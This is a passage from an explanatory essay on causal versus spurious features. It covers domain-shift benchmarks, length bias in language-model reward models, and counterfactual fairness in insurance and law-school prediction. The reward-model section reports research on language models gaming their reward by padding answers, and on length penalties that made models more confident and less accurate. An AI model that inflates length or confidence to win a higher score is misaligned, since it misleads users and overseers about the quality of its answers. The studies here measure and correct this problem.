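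In seven tasks, models lost significantly less accuracy in a new domain when they used all the features than when they used only the causal ones. The causal features had a smaller loss in only one task, hospital mortality, and only because the model always predicted the majority outcome. Such a model can be perfectly stable even though it ignores every patient's condition, so a small loss of accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model is useful.

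In all five tasks that included effects of the outcome, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains. On their own, these effects did no better than a constant answer in the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in new ones. They may help in combination but not alone because a yes-or-no prediction changes only when the estimated probability crosses 50%. Learning that a person has high blood pressure might raise their estimated chance of diabetes from 13% to 25%, which leaves the answer at "no". For someone whose weight and lifestyle already put the chance at 40%, the same information could change the answer to "yes".

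Automatic methods did no better. Invariant risk minimisation and four related methods could run on eight tasks, and they did not improve on ordinary models with the arguably causal features in any of them. Invariant causal prediction returned any causes in only one of six tasks. Another standard algorithm listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, when the causation runs the other way.

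The hand sorting must contain some mistakes, so Nastl and Hardt removed causal features one at a time, added features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of features for each task. They trained about 468,000 models for these checks. Subsets beat the full set in only one task, which was to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. All of these subsets left out the skill that the question tested, such as rounding. That skill almost certainly affects whether the student answers correctly, so even this exception does not support selecting causal features.

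Nastl and Hardt argue that the theorem's assumptions rarely hold in data like these, though they don't dispute the theorem itself. Mild changes between domains may not disturb the useful correlations enough to matter. For example, if two places differ only in how common each combination of features is, the best rule that uses all the features is the same in both. Causal effects can also vary from place to place. Smaller classes seem to have improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California. And a dataset may not record some of the causes.

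### When a cause is missing

Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, show how a missing cause can make a spurious feature valuable. An outcome Y has two causes, C₁ and C₂, but nobody has recorded C₁. Both causes also influence a third variable, X:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + e₁

X = C₁ − C₂ + e₂

C₁, C₂, e₁ and e₂ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. X neither causes Y nor results from it, so their link is spurious.

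With C₂ alone, the best prediction is Ŷ = C₂. It misses by C₁ + e₁, so its average squared error is 1 + 1 = 2.0. With X as well, the model can calculate X + C₂ = C₁ + e₂, which is a noisy measurement of the missing cause. Half of its variance is noise, so the best estimate of C₁ is (X + C₂)/2, and the prediction becomes

Ŷ = C₂ + (X + C₂)/2

This misses by C₁/2 − e₂/2 + e₁, so the error is 1/4 + 1/4 + 1 = 1.5. As with the noisy thermometer, a spurious feature helps because the model has no exact measurement of a common cause.

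Now suppose that developers fit both rules on this undisturbed data and use them in new environments.

| New environment | Error with C₂ alone | Error with C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Average of C₁ rises by 2 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Extra noise of variance 4 in C₂ | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Extra noise of variance 4 in X | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Only the last change makes X harmful. If the extra noise in X has variance v, the error of the rule with X is 1.5 + v/4, so using the recorded cause alone is better only when v exceeds 2, which means the variance of the noise in X has more than tripled. When the missing cause shifts, using the recorded cause alone is much worse than using it with X.

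Training on disturbed environments makes the model rely less on X. If the variance of e₂ averages 3 across the training environments, the model gives X + C₂ a weight of 1/4 instead of 1/2. Its error in the undisturbed environment rises slightly, to 1.63, but X remains useful until v exceeds 6.

Searching for invariance doesn't solve the problem. When the average of C₁ varies between environments, so does the relation between Y and every subset of the recorded features. Invariant causal prediction would therefore reject every subset, and a developer who then predicted the mean of Y would have an error of 3.0 even with no disturbance.

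This is a plausible explanation for much of what happened in the 16 tasks. Education, former smoking, sex and marital status leave out many causes of diabetes, and high blood pressure or obesity could carry information about the missing ones. But Zuo and Wang did not try to measure how much missing causes contribute to the advantage of using all features, and mild shifts could produce the same pattern.

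### Choosing features from unlabelled data

If a proxy helps in some environments and does harm in others, a developer would like to know which kind a model is in before the outcomes arrive. In the example, extra noise in X raises the variance of X but not that of C₂, whereas extra noise in C₂ raises both by the same amount. The developer can see this difference without observing Y. For the rule fitted on undisturbed data, X does harm exactly when its variance exceeds that of C₂ by more than 4, provided that C₁ keeps the same average and a variance of 1.

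Zuo and Wang built a method on this idea. The developer fits a separate predictor for each candidate subset of features, using all the training data. In each training environment, the developer records every predictor's error and a summary of the features, such as their variances and correlations. A simple model, such as a decision tree, learns from these records which subset to use for a given summary. In a new environment, the developer computes the summary from unlabelled data and uses the predictor this model selects.

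The method cannot always identify what has changed. Extra noise of variance 4 in either C₁ or X would raise the variance of X by 4, and the recorded features would look exactly the same in both cases. Dropping X raises the error from 2.5 to 6.0 if the noise is in C₁, but lowers it from 2.5 to 2.0 if the noise is in X. No rule based only on C₂ and X can be right in both cases, so the developer would need outside knowledge about which disturbance is more likely. The method also needs training environments where the proxy has already failed, and enough new cases to calculate a reliable summary.

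The gains were small on real data. Zuo and Wang predicted a measure of hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from four weather features, treating each of 730 days as an environment. Their method had an error of 33.78, compared with 35.08 for ordinary regression on all four features. Invariant causal prediction found no causes and had an error of 47.44. A more flexible model, which adjusted the weight of every feature to the day's summary, had the lowest error, at 30.37.

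But that flexibility can be risky. In a test on census incomes, where each state was an environment, the flexible model and the feature-choosing method performed almost equally well, and both were only slightly better than ordinary regression. When the researchers replaced the learned summary with a fixed one, the flexible model's error in Alaska rose to 24.11, because Alaska's summary was unlike that of any training state. Ordinary regression had an error of 0.78 there, and the feature-choosing method had an error of 0.89.

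### Whether the benchmarks break the right links

Defenders of causal methods reply that the usual tests are too easy. According to Zuo and Wang, Salaudeen and colleagues argued in 2025 that many benchmarks favour ordinary training because the spurious correlations it exploits still hold in the shifted test data. Averages can also hide failures caused by these correlations, as the OODSelect results suggest for chest X-rays.

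*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) distinguishes diversity shifts from correlation shifts, following an earlier benchmark study. In a diversity shift, the test data include kinds of input that were absent from training. In a correlation shift, a spurious correlation from the training data weakens or reverses. Causal features protect mainly against correlation shifts. According to *Spawrious* (2023), two widely used benchmark collections, DomainBed and WILDS, do not deliberately build in spurious correlations. In a WILDS task with satellite images, for instance, the labels are distributed differently in African and non-African regions, but the test images come from later years and do not reverse that pattern.

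When a benchmark does break the link, specialised training can help a lot. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that its method beat the accuracy of ordinary training by 38.9% on Waterbirds and 49.5% on a set of celebrity photographs. The method had access to a little unlabelled data from the new environment. But most competing methods did poorly in the same tests, and some did worse than ordinary training.

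Specialised methods may also help only when a spurious correlation breaks severely. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial spurious correlations to medical data. Specialised methods had a significant advantage only when the correlation was extreme and then reversed, and even then they did much worse than a model trained without the misleading clue.

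*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) makes a similar comparison, using handwritten digits whose colour was a misleading clue. With 500 training images, accuracy in the new environment was 69% for ordinary training, 72% for invariant risk minimisation and 82% for a model given the digits in grey. With 2,000 images, the figures were 90%, 91% and 93%. Someone who knew that colour was misleading could do better by removing it than by relying on an algorithm to discover this.

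These results show that ordinary training can fail badly when correlations reverse, which nobody in the dispute denies. They do not show how often this happens, because a benchmark built around a reversal cannot measure that. The 16 tasks are better evidence on that question because their shifts are natural. I would therefore give more weight to Nastl and Hardt than to the artificial reversals when moving a model that uses tabular data between existing groups or places.

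The 16 tasks are weaker evidence about what happens when people act on a prediction. None of the shifts between domains resembles a hospital starting to send asthma patients home because a model rates them as safe. Nastl and Hardt suggest that causal methods may help predict pneumonia deaths outside hospital and hospital deaths after a change in the clinical record system. In both cases, someone can say in advance which correlation will break and why.

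### Causes as a guide

A developer can also use causal knowledge without discarding the other features. *CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds new features by combining existing columns, for example by dividing one by another. The system first estimates a causal graph from the training data and sorts the columns into direct causes of the outcome, indirect causes and everything else. Three learning programs then choose a group of columns, an operation and, if needed, a second group. They receive a reward when a new feature improves predictions, and a larger one when it draws on likely causes.

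CAFE had the best score on 14 of 15 public datasets when compared with eight other ways of building features. Some margins were tiny, such as 0.947 against 0.946 for predicting Amazon employees' access to computer systems. Its largest lead on a classification task was in predicting the quality of white wine, where it scored 0.751 and the next best method 0.689. Grouping the wine columns by correlation instead of by estimated cause lowered the score by 8%, so the causal grouping itself seems to have helped.

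The advantage was larger under distribution shift. When Malarkkan and colleagues disturbed the features artificially, CAFE lost about a quarter to a third as much performance as the strongest correlation-based methods. But they designed these disturbances to leave the causal mechanisms unchanged, which is when causal features should do well. Their tests on census data are more informative, because nobody controlled what changed. They tested models from California on data from Texas and Ohio, and models from 2014 on data from 2018, and CAFE kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its original performance. In two of these three tests, a similar system without causal guidance did worse than the raw columns.

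Several of the 16 tasks also use American census data, but the two studies made different comparisons, so their results do not necessarily conflict. Nastl and Hardt removed the non-causal features, whereas CAFE keeps them available and only favours the causal ones. Malarkkan and colleagues did not test a version restricted to causes, and their estimated graph could be wrong, since it assumes linear relations and no hidden common causes. An error in that graph harms CAFE relatively little, because a useful column in the wrong group can still enter the model, but a model restricted to causes would exclude that column.

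## Answer length in reward models

A reward model predicts how much people would like an answer from a language model. Developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, whereas nobody was trying to raise the predictions in the 16 prediction tasks. If the reward model has learned to score longer answers higher, the language model learns to write longer answers, whether or not they are better.

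### From preferences to scores

To train a reward model, developers usually collect questions with two answers each and record which answer a rater chose. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the difference between the scores sets the predicted probability that a rater prefers A to B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

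The developers then adjust the language model to raise the average score of its answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback. A simpler alternative, best-of-N selection, generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

### Padding as an intervention

An invented example shows what can go wrong. Let Q be an answer's quality and L its length, both measured relative to the average. Better answers tend to be longer, so L = Q + e₁. Raters care only about quality, which the reward model can't observe directly. It gets only a noisy measure of quality from the text, M = Q + e₂. Q, e₁ and e₂ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

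Length is a useful feature for judging answers that already exist. As with the noisy thermometer and the ice cream, the best estimate of quality is (M + L)/3, which has an average squared error of 0.33, compared with 0.50 for the best estimate that ignores length.

Suppose the language model pads every answer, adding 3 to its length without changing its quality. This is an intervention on L. The average score rises by 1 and the error rises to 1.33, which is worse than the 1.00 from giving every answer the average score. The ice cream promotion also broke a correlation, but the discounts had nothing to do with the forecast. Here, training makes answers longer because longer answers score higher.

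Training could also raise the score by improving quality. One more unit of quality raises both M and L by 1, which adds 2/3 to the score, while one unit of padding adds 1/3. Padding therefore raises the score with less effort whenever a unit of quality takes more than twice as much effort to produce as a unit of padding. Lengthening an answer is usually much easier for a language model than gaining the knowledge to improve it.

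In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much this happens in practice. They used three sets of preferences: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack), and artificial preferences between replies in conversations (RLCD). Lengths are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Dataset | How often the longer answer won | Correlation of score with length | Average length before and after training | Share of score gain not due to length |
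|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

The researchers calculated the last column by grouping answers of similar length and comparing scores before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from longer answers. The data only slightly favoured longer answers, but the reward models relied heavily on length. Their most confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly favoured the longer answer, which fits the simplicity bias described with the chest X-rays.

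Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting answers beat the original language model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% when the model was trained on the learned reward. The judges were language models and may have favoured longer answers, but picking the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of the time, even though those answers were longer still. Training for length with a penalty for drifting from the original model seems to have made the answers more descriptive as well as longer.

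The problem extends beyond the small models of 2023. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that standard training against a reward model doubled the average answer length of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. The paper's method, which rescales the rewards, kept the average at 1,178 while raising a benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8, so better answers did not require the extra thousand tokens.

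### What raters respond to

In the invented example, quality is a common cause of length and of the rater's choice, and length merely accompanies what raters like. But raters may also like length itself, which adds an arrow to the graph:

Quality → length

Quality → rater's choice

Length → rater's choice

Suppose a rater's approval is Q + L/2, where Q is the answer's quality and L is its length. Padding an answer by 3 then raises approval by 1.5 without changing quality. Length is a cause of the label, and an experiment on raters would confirm it, but length is still irrelevant to the goal of better answers. Calling a feature "causal" therefore means little unless we say what it causes. The care-management algorithm had a similar fault, since it predicted cost well when the goal was to find need.

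The remedy depends on why raters prefer longer answers. If length only accompanies quality, a developer can collect more comparisons in which the longer answer is worse, and the reward model will learn to give length less weight. If raters like length itself, they will favor the longer answers in those comparisons too, so the model will keep rewarding length unless the developer overrides that preference.

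*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared people's and models' preferences on the same pairs of answers. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one of five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Models favoured the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Across the five features, the exaggerated feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a reward model. This suggests that reward models give more weight to such features than people do. The evidence is weaker for length alone, because the averages cover all five features and the rewrites added redundant phrases, which people may dislike more than ordinary length.

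*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,396 people's ratings of 29,347 natural answers from 21 language models. Among answers to the same prompt, features such as length and formatting predicted ratings at least as well as text measures of the qualities people had been asked about, such as factuality. People who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight, and people who asked for longer ones gave it more. Some of the link between length and ratings therefore probably reflects a real preference about length, though longer answers may also have contained more information.

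Length can be part of the goal for someone who wants detail. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that the best length depends on the task, since a summary should be more concise than creative writing. They also describe how a rater's expertise can be a common cause of both the answers the rater sees and the ones the rater prefers. Medical experts ask specialised questions, which lead to detailed answers full of jargon, and they also like such answers. A reward model trained on their choices could wrongly favour equally detailed answers for a layperson.

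*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that raters' preferred answers to clinical cases were systematically longer, and that preference was negatively associated with the criteria most important for safety.

### Whether current models still favour length

Longer answers may be better in other ways, so a correlation between score and length doesn't show that a reward model responds to length. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a language model to rewrite each answer with one attribute changed. These rewrites also make unrequested changes, such as correcting typos. *RATE* therefore rewrites each answer twice, for example from short to long and back to short, and compares the scores of the two rewrites. Both have corrected typos, so the corrections cancel out.

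The method was tested on film reviews, with typos added to those that began with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6. Rewriting it to begin with a consonant raised the score to −5.6, and rewriting it again to begin with a vowel left the score at −5.6. The score rose because the first rewrite removed the typos, and the first letter had no effect.

On several leading reward models, the double rewrites gave a much smaller estimate of length's effect than the simple comparison did. Reber and colleagues conclude that the reported "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of how researchers measured it. Their method assumes that lengthening and shortening a response introduce the same unwanted changes, which may not hold if the longer rewrite also adds information.

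Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five openly available reward models on school maths problems, where an answer can be longer without being more correct. They gave each model a wrong answer and a right answer of ordinary length, then replaced the right answer with a wordier version, averaging 477 words instead of 171. An older model did no better than chance with the ordinary answers but usually picked the right answer when it was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one.

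One of these newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B, still gave longer answers higher scores on a broad benchmark, with a correlation of 0.27. A developer who looked only at that correlation might have added a length penalty and worsened the model's bias against long answers.

Language models that act as judges can still be biased toward longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared 50 answers with expanded versions that added mostly filler, and 25 complete answers with versions cut to about 40% of their length. Three judges favoured the padded answers, with bias scores of 0.24 to 0.44. They also picked the complete answer over the cut one 88% to 100% of the time, but a preference for either length or quality would explain that result, so only the padded pairs can distinguish between the two.

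### Taking length out of the reward

One correction is to balance the data so that longer and shorter answers win equally often. Singhal and colleagues tried this on their three datasets, with very different results. On Stack, the trained language model's answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257 and won 57% of comparisons against answers from standard training. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation between score and length hardly changed.

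Another correction subtracts a penalty for each token. In the invented example, removing length from the estimate raises the error on ordinary answers from 0.33 to 0.50, but padding an answer no longer raises the estimate. But real answers have more than two features, and a penalty on one can lead training to exploit another instead. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model four times with no penalty and four times with each of two penalty sizes. The table compares the runs with no penalty to those with the larger one.

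| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The answers got shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate. Dropping expressions of doubt raises the reward in two ways, because it shortens the answer and because reward models tend to score confident answers higher. Some of the lost accuracy could also come from cutting useful words. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed these problems.

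Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if the tester knows every answer's true quality. This is because the language model's new answers may differ from the test answers in ways that matter. A developer has to use the corrected reward to train the model or select its answers, and then examine the resulting answers, including their length, confidence and flattery. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with all the evidence this requires.

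### Training on what should matter

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method from Google DeepMind and academic collaborators that starts from the features that should affect the score. A language model lists the attributes that make an answer to a given question good, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time, and the reward model learns to score the better version higher.

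These rewrites can change length too, since a clearer answer may be longer. Crome therefore also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. An accurate long answer about vaccines and a vague short one are equally useless to someone asking how to mend a bicycle. For a tie, the loss is

−½ × [log P(A preferred to B) + log P(B preferred to A)]

which is lowest when the two scores are equal. The reward model thus learns not to give credit for length or style when neither answer addresses the question, and the developer never has to list the spurious features. The tie labels also don't come from raters, so they can counteract a taste for length that the raters really have.

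The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs, for reward models built on Google's Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons.

| Training | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

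With another base model, Crome scored 61.7% on hard chat, below RRM's 64.8%. Some of Crome's advantage may come from the knowledge of the language model that writes the extra pairs. When the researchers used a weaker one, Crome's average was 85.2%, still above RRM's. The benchmark doesn't isolate length, so these figures measure reward models' general accuracy.

Best-of-N selection is closer to real use, because the reward model's mistakes are more likely to affect the outcome as N grows. With 4 candidates, a language-model judge preferred Crome's choice in 28% of cases and the ordinary reward model's in 14%, with ties in the rest. With 32 candidates, the figures were 45% and 22%.

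### Reward models that ignore the picture

Length is only one of the shortcuts in preference data. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, studied reward models that score answers to questions about images. They trained one model on each of three datasets and tested each model on all three. Average accuracy was 91.4% on new examples from a model's own training dataset but 68.1% on the other two datasets.

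The models relied little on the images. Removing the images from both training and testing lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on average when models were tested on the same dataset they were trained on. In one dataset, POVID, the rejected answers were standard answers with false details inserted, and models could identify them from the wording alone. A model trained on POVID scored 100% on POVID and 47.8% on one of the other datasets.

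Answer length did not predict preference consistently across these datasets. The preferred answer was longer in 67.8% of pairs in one dataset but only 31.5% in POVID, so a model that learned to favor longer answers from the first would usually be wrong on the second. Models given no images remained accurate on test sets balanced for length, so they must have used other features of the text.

The researchers' correction trains two reward models side by side, one with the images and one without. Each example's weight in training the first model is

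loss without image / (loss with image + loss without image)

Suppose the model with the image gives the right answer a probability of 70%. If the text-only model gives it 95%, the example gets a weight of 0.13, because the text alone is enough to predict the answer. If the text-only model gives it 20%, the weight is 0.82. Training therefore concentrates on examples where the image matters. Developers discard the text-only model afterwards.

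The correction raised average accuracy on the six out-of-distribution tests from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the home datasets fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. It also helped when the reward models chose among 64 answers. On one benchmark of visual questions, a language model scored 43.4 without selection, 39.9 with selection by an ordinary reward model trained on one of the datasets, and 44.5 with selection by the corrected version.

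## Red cars and accident risk: counterfactual fairness

Penalising length can lead a reward model to favour some other irrelevant feature. Deleting a protected attribute can also backfire, by creating a gap in predictions between groups that would not appear if the predictor had access to the attribute. The standard example comes from *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017).

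A car insurer wants to predict accidents but cannot observe how aggressively people drive. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, for reasons unrelated to driving, but have no more accidents than anyone else.

Group → car colour ← aggression → accidents

Like ice cream sales and forest fires, car colour and accidents have a common cause. Colour therefore helps to predict accidents, but repainting a car would not make it safer. Unlike ice cream sales, colour also depends on the driver's group, so the insurer's errors fall more heavily on one group than on the other.

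### What happens when the insurer ignores race

The following numbers are invented. Let A be the driver's group, 0 or 1, with half of all drivers in each. Aggression U has mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups. The colour score is X = A + U, and the accident index is Y = U.

An insurer who may not use A looks for the best straight-line rule based on colour. The covariance of X and Y is 1. The variance of X is 1.25, of which 1 comes from aggression and 0.25 from group membership. The best weight is therefore 1/1.25 = 0.8, and the rule is

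Ŷ = 0.8 × (X − 0.5)

where 0.5 is the average colour score. The average prediction is 0.4 in group 1 and −0.4 in group 0. The rule rates one group 0.8 higher, although both groups have the same average number of accidents.

If the insurer includes A, ordinary training finds the rule Ŷ = X − A, which equals U. The gap disappears and the average squared error falls from 0.2 to zero. (Real accidents also depend on luck, which would add the same amount to both errors.) The model needs A to subtract the part of the colour score that comes from group membership. Sex played the same role in the music test that Ashurst and colleagues describe. Kusner and colleagues prove that this happens in any linear model with this graph, as long as none of the effects is zero.

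Adding the attribute is enough here only because group membership does not affect accidents. Suppose instead that members of group 1 live where the roads are worse, which adds 0.5 to their accident index, so Y = U + A/2.

| Rule | Gap, same roads | Error, same roads | Gap, worse roads | Error, worse roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Colour and group | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
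| Aggression only (X − A, plus a constant) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |

When group 1 has worse roads, the most accurate rule charges its members more because of them. A rule based only on colour overstates the difference between the groups. A rule based only on aggression removes the difference but is less accurate than either of the others. Whether drivers should pay for bad roads in their neighbourhood is a moral question, and Kusner and colleagues' definition of fairness rules this out here.

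### Counterfactual fairness in three steps

A predictor is counterfactually fair if each person would have received the same prediction had they belonged to a different group. Formally, for a person in group a with features x, and for every other group a′ and every possible prediction y,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here Ŷ(a′) is the prediction the person would have received if A had been a′. Both sides are conditional on the person's actual features and group, so the definition compares a person with the same person in a counterfactual world.

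Checking it requires a causal model with an equation for every variable. Take a driver in group 1 with a colour score of 1.5.

1. Infer the driver's background factors. Since X = A + U, the driver's aggression is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.
2. Change the attribute. Set A to 0 and leave aggression at 0.5.
3. Predict again, after recalculating everything that depends on A. The colour score becomes 0 + 0.5 = 0.5.

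The colour-only prediction falls from 0.8 to 0, so that rule is unfair. The rule X − A gives 0.5 both times, so it is fair, even though it uses A.

A simpler audit would change the group in the driver's record and leave the colour alone, but it would misjudge both rules. The colour-only prediction would stay at 0.8 and pass, while X − A would rise from 0.5 to 1.5 and fail. Both errors arise because a driver in group 0 with a colour score of 1.5 is a different, more aggressive person.

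If the predictor makes yes-or-no decisions, an auditor can run the three steps on everyone in a dataset and calculate the share of decisions that change. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) uses separate rates for refusals that become approvals and approvals that become refusals.

The safest way to satisfy the definition is to use only features that the protected attribute does not affect, but few or no such features may exist. A developer can instead assume that a hidden factor, such as talent, influences the recorded features, and estimate that factor for each person. With stronger assumptions, the developer can calculate the hidden part exactly, as with X − A.

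### The law-school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tried the last two approaches on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task was to predict a student's first-year average from undergraduate grades and the score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. The researchers believed that race and sex affected all three, so they could not use either predictor directly.

Their first fair model assumes that "knowledge", a hidden factor unrelated to race and sex, influences college grades, exam scores and first-year grades. It estimates each student's knowledge and predicts from that. The second model subtracts the part of each score that race and sex predict, and uses what remains. Rosenblatt and Witter later repeated the experiment in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022). The table gives the typical prediction error (the square root of the average squared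 error).

| Model | Kusner and colleagues | Rosenblatt and Witter |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.873 | 0.881 |
| Without race and sex | 0.894 | 0.933 |
| Fair: estimated knowledge | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Fair: what race and sex do not predict | 0.918 | 0.908 |

In the original experiment, the fair models' errors were 5% to 6% higher than those of the model with all features. Some of this increase is intended, because the errors are measured against recorded first-year grades. If race affects those grades unfairly, a fair model should not reproduce them exactly.

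The researchers also simulated what the students' scores would have been if their race or sex had been different. Changing race altered the predictions of the model that used all features and, to a lesser extent, the model that left out race and sex. Changing sex made little difference, because sex had little effect on scores in the fitted causal model. But the simulation assumed that the "knowledge" model was true, so it cannot be used to check whether that model describes real students.

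One of the assumptions can be tested, namely the second fair model's assumption that what remains of each score after the subtraction is unrelated to race and sex. Rosenblatt and Witter compared four groups defined by race and sex, and found that what remained of the exam scores differed between them by far more than chance would explain. The data therefore contradict the assumption, which makes this model's smaller error than the other fair model's less impressive.

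### Three ways to compare groups

Nobody can observe the same person in two groups, so auditors usually compare the groups instead. Researchers use three main measures, defined here for yes-or-no predictions.

| Measure | What must be equal between groups |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of people who get a positive prediction |
| Equalised odds | The share who get a positive prediction, among people with the same actual outcome |
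| Calibration | The share who have the outcome, among people with the same prediction |

These measures usually conflict when the outcome is more common in one group. Anthis and Veitch (2023) argue in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* that the source of the bias in the data determines which measure matches counterfactual fairness. They reason that a counterfactually fair predictor can use only information that group membership does not affect, so the matching measure depends on how that information is related to group membership in the data.

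Suppose first that the outcomes are wrongly recorded. For example, police might record more of the crimes committed by one race, although race does not affect who commits them. Information unaffected by race then has the same distribution in both groups, and so do predictions based on it, which satisfies demographic parity.

In other datasets, the outcome affects who is included. Imagine an illness that affects half of each group, with a symptom that appears in 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy people. Members of group 1 visit a certain clinic mostly when they are ill, while members of group 0 go there for check-ups and go elsewhere when they are ill. In the clinic's records, 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0 have the illness. A rule that predicts illness whenever the symptom is present is counterfactually fair, since group membership does not affect the symptom. Its results in the records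 are as follows.

| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictions, everyone | 74% | 26% |
| Positive predictions, ill people | 80% | 80% |
| Positive predictions, healthy people | 20% | 20% |
| Actually ill, among positive predictions | 97% | 31% |

The rule satisfies equalised odds but fails the other two measures. An auditor who insisted on demographic parity would reject a fair rule.

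Calibration is the group fairness measure that corresponds to counterfactual fairness when the features affect who is included in the data. For example, a bank might have repayment data only for its customers, and people's financial records and group might both have influenced whether they joined. Among those customers, the information that a person's group doesn't affect is correlated with group membership, but people who match on that information repay at the same rate in both groups.

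The clinic example also shows why Anthis and Veitch question the supposed trade-off between fairness and accuracy. A model trained on the symptom and the group would predict illness for everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0. It would be right for 90% of the clinic's patients but only 50% of the whole population, while the symptom rule would be right for 80% of both. Anthis and Veitch prove that the best counterfactually fair predictor on the biased data is also the most accurate predictor on unbiased data if the features affect who is included, or if the outcome does and is equally common overall in both datasets. They have no such result for wrongly recorded outcomes, because the true outcomes are missing from the training data.

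They tested this on American census data, adding an artificial protected attribute and one type of bias at a time. In the accuracy columns, the first figure is for an ordinary model that used the attribute and the second is for the fair model. The last three columns give the fair model's gap between groups on each measure.

| Added bias | Accuracy, biased data | Accuracy, unbiased data | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Calibration |
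|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly recorded outcomes | 82.8%, 77.0% | 80.3%, 82.0% | 0.00 | 0.09 | −0.82 |
| Outcome affects inclusion | 87.7%, 86.1% | 85.7%, 86.6% | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Features affect inclusion | 86.6%, 86.6% | 87.0%, 87.0% | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The expected gap is close to zero in every row, but accuracy on unbiased data improves by at most two percentage points. The researchers also built each bias to fit the theory, so the experiment confirms the mathematics but does not show how often real data have one of these three forms.

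The theory requires that the features contain a part that group membership does not affect and that, once the group is known, this part carries all the features' information about the outcome. The red-car example fails this condition because colour mixes group and aggression in a single number. Anthis and Veitch construct their fair model by averaging an ordinary model's predictions for each person as a member of each group. For the red cars, the average of X and X − 1 is X − 0.5, which has a gap of 1.0 between the groups, worse than the 0.8 gap from ignoring group membership.

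Another assumption is that causal effects do not cancel out exactly. This may be reasonable for a predictor that nobody has adjusted, but training a model to satisfy demographic parity can produce this cancellation. Passing the test is then much weaker evidence of counterfactual fairness.

### Whether it is only demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter make the stronger claim that counterfactual fairness is "basically" demographic parity in all cases. If so, developers could skip the causal model and equalise the groups' predictions directly. Two simple methods that do this had errors of 0.919 and 0.921 on the law-school data, about the same as the fair models.

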